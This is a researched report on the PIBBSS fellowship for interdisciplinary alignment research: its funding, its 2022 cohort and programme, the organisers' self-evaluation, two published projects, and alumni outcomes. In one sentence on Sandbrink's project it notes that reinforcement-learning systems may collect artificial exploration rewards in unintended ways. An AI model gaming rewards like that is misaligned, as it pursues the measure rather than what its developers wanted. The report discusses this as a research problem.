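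An unofficial copy of the Principles of Intelligence home page describes the group as a "non-profit research organization". It lists Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Cooperative AI Foundation as funders, but not the LTFF. Because the copy's origin is unknown, it is weak evidence of who the current donors are, though the description fits the charity in the grant records.

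The organisation now receives money on behalf of other projects, much as the Swiss groups and Epistea once did for PIBBSS. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund named it as the receiving charity for The Alignment Journal, which was to get $170,000, and for Iliad, which was to get $20,000 and a matching pledge of $159,000. Iliad runs courses and research programmes in technical alignment. Its *Announcement* describes a summer 2026 fellowship with PrincInt that grew out of a residency the two had piloted together.

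## What happened in the first fellowship, summer 2022

The organisers received 121 applications. They gave about 60 applicants a work task, interviewed about 40 and ended up with 20 fellows. These figures, and most of the public information about the summer, come from a retrospective that the organisers published on 11 December 2022, about three months after the fellowship ended.

Besides the five or so philosophers, the cohort had about four people from physics and complex systems research, four neuroscientists or computational cognitive scientists, three biologists, two economists, a chemist and a computational social scientist. The organisers had wanted people from outside the field of AI risk and alignment, and most of the fellows were. Six of the 20 had almost no earlier contact with the subject, ten had heard of it but had never taken part in technical discussions of it, and four had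 taken part in such discussions.

### The programme

Before the research began, the fellows spent six weeks in a reading group on AI risk. They then worked on their projects for twelve weeks, with 14 mentors between them. One mentor, Peter Eckersley, died near the end of the summer.

Fellows could work from a shared office in Prague or remotely. All of them had weekly check-ins and a talk roughly every two weeks. Speakers included alignment researchers, such as Alex Turner, and people from other fields, such as Michael Levin, who spoke about agency at different levels of biological systems.

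The whole group met twice. At the first retreat, outside Oxford, the organisers introduced the main arguments about AI risk and gave lectures on information theory and on reinforcement learning, a method of training a system by rewarding it for what it does. Other sessions covered how to reason about systems that don't exist yet and how to tell an analogy from a disanalogy. The second retreat was near Prague, next to a summer school on AI alignment, a few weeks before the fellowship ended. Fellows presented their work and practised finding the exact point that a scientific disagreement depended on. One disagreement was about whether internal representations play a different kind of role in human thinking than they do in the behaviour of a cell.

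### How the organisers judged the results

The organisers thought at least 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress on promising research. They believed 11 to 15 had gained significant exposure to AI risk and alignment. They also believed the fellowship had made a significant difference to 12, many of whom had known little or nothing about the subject before. Some fellows had changed their research direction or taken new jobs. The organisers counted three to five lasting collaborations between fellows and mentors.

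Exposure is a modest measure, because anyone who attended a six-week reading group and two retreats on AI risk would have had a good deal of it. The figure of 12 is more interesting, but it is an estimate of what would have happened without the fellowship, and the organisers had no comparison group. They could have formed a rough one from the about 20 people who reached the interview stage and did not become fellows. Following them for a year or two would have given some idea of how many such people go into alignment research anyway.

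When Hubinger recommended the first grant, he had worried that people from such varied fields would not stay involved. The organisers had seen nothing to confirm this, but thought it was largely too early to tell. They also thought that focusing on research was a healthy way to change careers, because any change of direction would then be a side effect of the work.

Ten of the 14 mentors answered a survey. Six said the fellowship had been a better use of their time than the alternative, two said it had been equally good, and the other two apparently thought it had been worse. Even if the four who did not answer were all dissatisfied, a majority of the mentors would still have been content, which is a decent result for a first attempt. But the survey was small, the mentors had chosen the projects themselves, and their answers were about the use of their time. A mentor could be glad to have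 taken part in a project that produced little research, because the benefits mentors listed also included new perspectives and possible future collaborators.

Ammann and Nesic wrote in January 2023 that they had been "overall pleased with the results", but the organisers were judging their own programme while applying for money to run it again. Still, they were franker in the retrospective than they needed to be, and its least flattering parts are probably the most reliable.

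### Results by research area

The organisers sorted the projects by target domain, the part of alignment research each was meant to inform. Some of the numbers are approximate.

| Research area | Fellows | Projects | Typical subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 5 | 4 | Agency, optimisation and cognition |
| Alignment of complex systems | 4 | 3 | Adaptive systems of different types and sizes |
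| Digital minds and brain-inspired alignment | 2 | 2 | How minds work, and whether artificial ones could matter morally |
| Foundations of prosaic alignment | 5 | 5 | Learning human values, seeing inside networks, deception by machines |
| Experimental and applied prosaic alignment | 2 | 2 | Machine learning experiments and engineering |
| Ethics of machine learning | 2 | 2 | Effects of AI on what people know, and trade-offs between values in research |

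Projects in the first three areas made progress most consistently, which the organisers attributed to shared vocabulary. Decision theorists already ask what makes a choice rational and what it means to have a goal, and researchers in agent foundations ask much the same questions about AI. The same is true of complexity researchers and cognitive scientists in the neighbouring areas. The fellowship only had to nudge them towards those of their own questions that mattered most for alignment.

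Even in these three areas, the organisers said that only about half of the projects had gained research momentum, which would be four or five out of nine. They also pointed out that any benefit to AI safety would be indirect. A better theory of agency might help people predict how AI systems will behave, or help interpretability researchers (who study what happens inside a trained network) decide what to look for, but it does not make any particular system safer.

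Prosaic alignment was harder for fellows, who tried to apply cognitive science, evolutionary biology and statistical mechanics to current machine learning methods. Mentors were less excited about the outcomes than in other areas. Fellows had to build new concepts before they could apply what they knew. The organisers gave the example of evolution. Applying a result from evolutionary theory to deep learning requires knowing which features of natural selection correspond to which features of training, and nobody had a good enough account of that. TJ's proposal about basins of robustness had this difficulty.

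The foundational prosaic projects that went well were mostly those of fellows who already knew some machine learning. The correlation is weak, with only five projects, but it makes sense. The original plan was for the mentor to supply the knowledge of AI and the fellow to supply the rest. This seems not to have worked well when the details of machine learning mattered, because a fellow who doesn't know how training works can't easily notice where an analogy with it fails. The organisers admitted that they had not taught enough machine learning to make up for this. For the next round, they planned to add lessons on machine learning algorithms and interpretability, and to give more weight to prior experience when choosing fellows for prosaic projects.

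The fellowship went best where the two fields already used similar language, and it struggled where translation was most needed. This is awkward for the theory of epistemic translation. The founders had hoped to bring in knowledge of natural systems that alignment researchers lacked. A philosopher working on rational choice is a useful addition to agent foundations, but that kind of exchange was already happening before the fellowship.

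The published numbers are too imprecise to measure the gap between areas. If "momentum" meant about the same as "interesting progress", five or six of the eleven fellows in the first three areas made such progress, and between zero and five of the other nine would have done so. Five of nine would be at least as high a proportion as in the first three areas. The evidence for a difference is therefore the impressions of the organisers and of the mentors, who had seen the work.

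The organisers said less about the remaining areas. They valued the two ethics projects partly for including well-argued disagreement about AI risk. They noted a danger that experimental work presented as safety research would mainly make AI more capable, and thought the fellows doing this work were aware of it.

### The shortage of published work

The organisers said concrete output was perhaps the main thing to improve. They were fairly happy with the fellows' thinking, but by the end of the summer too little of it was in a form that other people could read. They partly blamed academic incentives. Many fellows had careers in which journal articles count but forum posts don't, so they aimed for papers, which take much longer. Outside commitments could also reduce the time fellows gave to a project or influence which project they chose.

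The retrospective praised three lines of work by name: how brains shape their own rewards, a dynamical systems view of goal-directed behaviour, and how well people would resist manipulation by future AI. It did not link to any of them. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why, and another guessed that there was nothing to link to yet.

The organisers replied that they had left out individual projects because they were writing for people who run similar programmes. They said so little was public because some fellows had submitted manuscripts to academic venues, some were still working and wanted to wait, and some projects were meant only to inform the mentor's own research. Other projects needed checking for errors, or for information that might be dangerous to spread. The organisers had let fellows and mentors decide whether to publish, and they offered to discuss a fuller evaluation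 with assessors in private.

These are all ordinary reasons for delay, but they meant that an outsider in December 2022 had almost no way to check the claim of 6 to 10 successes. Among the posts from that summer that LessWrong lists under PIBBSS, only two are progress reports by a team of fellows and mentors. Both appeared under Daniel Herrmann's name, on 30 June and 5 August.

### Two projects that left a public record

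Herrmann's second post, *Bridging expected utility maximization and optimization* (2022), is a good example of the work that went smoothly. It lists its four authors by first name only. "Josiah" is presumably Josiah Lopez-Wild, the fellow for whom the Long-Term Future Fund bought a computer, and "Abram" is presumably the alignment researcher Abram Demski.

They started from the standard account of a rational agent in economics and philosophy. Such an agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by how likely the agent thinks it is. This account predicts almost nothing by itself, because even a rock can count as a perfect maximiser if one says that its strongest preference is to sit still. The team wanted to know what would have to be true of a maximiser for an observer to expect it to succeed.

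For this they used a definition of optimisation by Alex Flint, another alignment researcher. Roughly, an optimising system moves from many starting points towards a small set of target states, and keeps doing so when disturbed. The rock doesn't meet this definition because its set of target states is no smaller than the set of all states it could be in.

The team then tried to put both ideas into one mathematical setting. They treated each possible history of the system as a path through its states, and assigned probabilities and utilities to sets of paths. This let them use a rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. If an event p can come about in several mutually exclusive ways p₁, p₂ and so on, its desirability is the average of theirs, weighted by how likely each is given p:

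Des(p) = Σ P(pᵢ | p) × Des(pᵢ)

A goal is then a set of paths the agent finds desirable, and one can ask whether a maximiser reaches it from more starting points than a poor decision-maker.

They had trouble defining a "small" target. One natural definition is that the target is improbable, but a powerful optimiser makes its target probable, and therefore no longer small. One commenter suggested measuring how likely the target would be if there were no agent. The team answered that this is sometimes hard to specify and might not give a definition of an optimising system. They were inclined to accept that whether something counts as an optimiser depends on the observer's beliefs. They said that the work was unfinished. It is competent exploratory work by people using tools they already had, and some alignment researchers would have recognised the problem at once.

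The other project took longer to appear. Kai Sandbrink, a doctoral student in computational neuroscience at Oxford, worked on the motivation of systems trained by reinforcement learning. When rewards are rare, developers often add artificial ones to keep the system exploring, but the system may then collect these in ways nobody intended. Sandbrink's fellowship project aimed to have the system learn a motivation for exploring safely, which would guide its choices before it acted, according to *Kai Sandbrink*, a Future of Life Institute profile in Sandbrink's own words.

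Sandbrink, Christian and colleagues published a variant of the idea two years after the fellowship, in *Can reinforcement learning model learning across development?* (2024). Patrick Butlin, who had suggested one of the sample projects in the introductory post, was a co-author. The team built an agent with two parts. One part starts each "life" with no knowledge and learns from rewards. The other, which represents motives inherited through evolution, is a small neural network trained over 500,000 lives. In most of the tests, this network receives only the agent's past actions as input. The two parts have equal weight in every decision.

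The test was a choice among ten options with unknown payouts, repeated 100 times. The agent earned 87.7 on average. A standard rule that favours seldom-tried options earned 72.9, and one that chose at random half the time earned 59.9. The agent's learned motivation did better largely because it explored early and explored less later. The hand-written rules had to give exploration half the weight until the end, which made them fairly weak baselines. When payouts had a 50% chance of changing at every step, the half-random rule earned 17 and the agent earned 12.

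The paper is a contribution to cognitive science, presented as a model of how animals develop over a lifetime, and safe exploration is no longer its main subject. The organisers had said that academic incentives would cause much this kind of shift. Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) also presented a version at a machine learning workshop as *Using Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation in RL to Model Learning Across Development*. The research was evidently productive, and Sandbrink was later supervising a student on extensions of it, but it is less clear how much it has contributed to AI safety.

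Another fellow was organising a workshop on AI risk at a 2023 conference on artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in software and robots. The workshop took place, and *AI would be a lot less alarming if we understood agents*, a talk from it, credits Rory Greig and Simon McGregor with organising it. One of them may have been the fellow.

### What changed in later rounds

The organisers thought they had done well at attracting philosophers, physicists and brain scientists, and acceptably with biologists. They had done badly with legal and political theorists, institutional economists and analytical sociologists, although the call for applications had named legal theory and political economy. They considered this a missed opportunity. Fellows with little research experience also found the summer difficult without more structure, and the organisers became less willing to accept people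 below graduate level.

They decided that the fellowship was worth repeating, and it still runs, with a first winter cohort in Cape Town from November 2026. They also suggested a longer programme for people who could already do independent research, and in October 2023 PIBBSS began inviting applications for research affiliates. From 2023 PIBBSS held a symposium at the end of the summer, which gave fellows a deadline for having work to present.

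### Later careers and outside opinion

Herrmann is now an assistant professor of philosophy at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. In a testimonial for Principles of Intelligence, he said that the 2022 fellowship still influenced how he thought about his work and had helped him see how to connect academic philosophy with AI safety. This is an encouraging answer to Hubinger's question, but the question is hard to score because Herrmann stayed in academia and kept an interest in alignment, which may or may not count as staying in the field.

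Jan Kirchner more clearly changed fields, moving from neuroscience into alignment research. He now works at Anthropic and credits the fellowship with introducing him to the community. His testimonial does not give a year, but he was probably in the first cohort, since a PIBBSS funding request first posted in 2024 already quotes him as the mentor of a later fellow.

With Sandbrink and Lopez-Wild, that makes four of the 20. They are a selected sample, because fellows get noticed when they publish or when PIBBSS chooses to advertise them. A fellow who left alignment after the summer would not be noticed in either way. Principles of Intelligence also counts 73 alumni "placed in government, AI safety labs, and universities". That total covers several years, and because many fellows came from universities, it could include some who simply went back.

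The closest thing to an outside evaluation is *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024), in which Ryan Kidd of MATS (formerly SERI MATS) explained a $25,000 grant. He thought PIBBSS had a decent record of recruiting experienced academics from outside computer science, and that it supported speculative research which other institutions neglected. But he worried that it might be drifting towards more conventional work on interpretability, and urged it to "embrace the weird".

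When Kidd assessed PIBBSS two years later, he cited Adam Shai, Martín Soto and Gabriel Weil as examples of its success. Shai was a later affiliate and Weil a fellow in 2023. Kidd had not examined how PIBBSS selected applicants, and he admitted that he did not really know how to evaluate this kind of research and would rather defer to experts, including PIBBSS itself. Another donor, Gavin Leech, commented on the funding request that impressive newcomers to AI safety quite often turned out to have entered through PIBBSS. Leech disclosed that he had once volunteered on its admissions team, and the organisers had thanked him for his help with the first fellowship.
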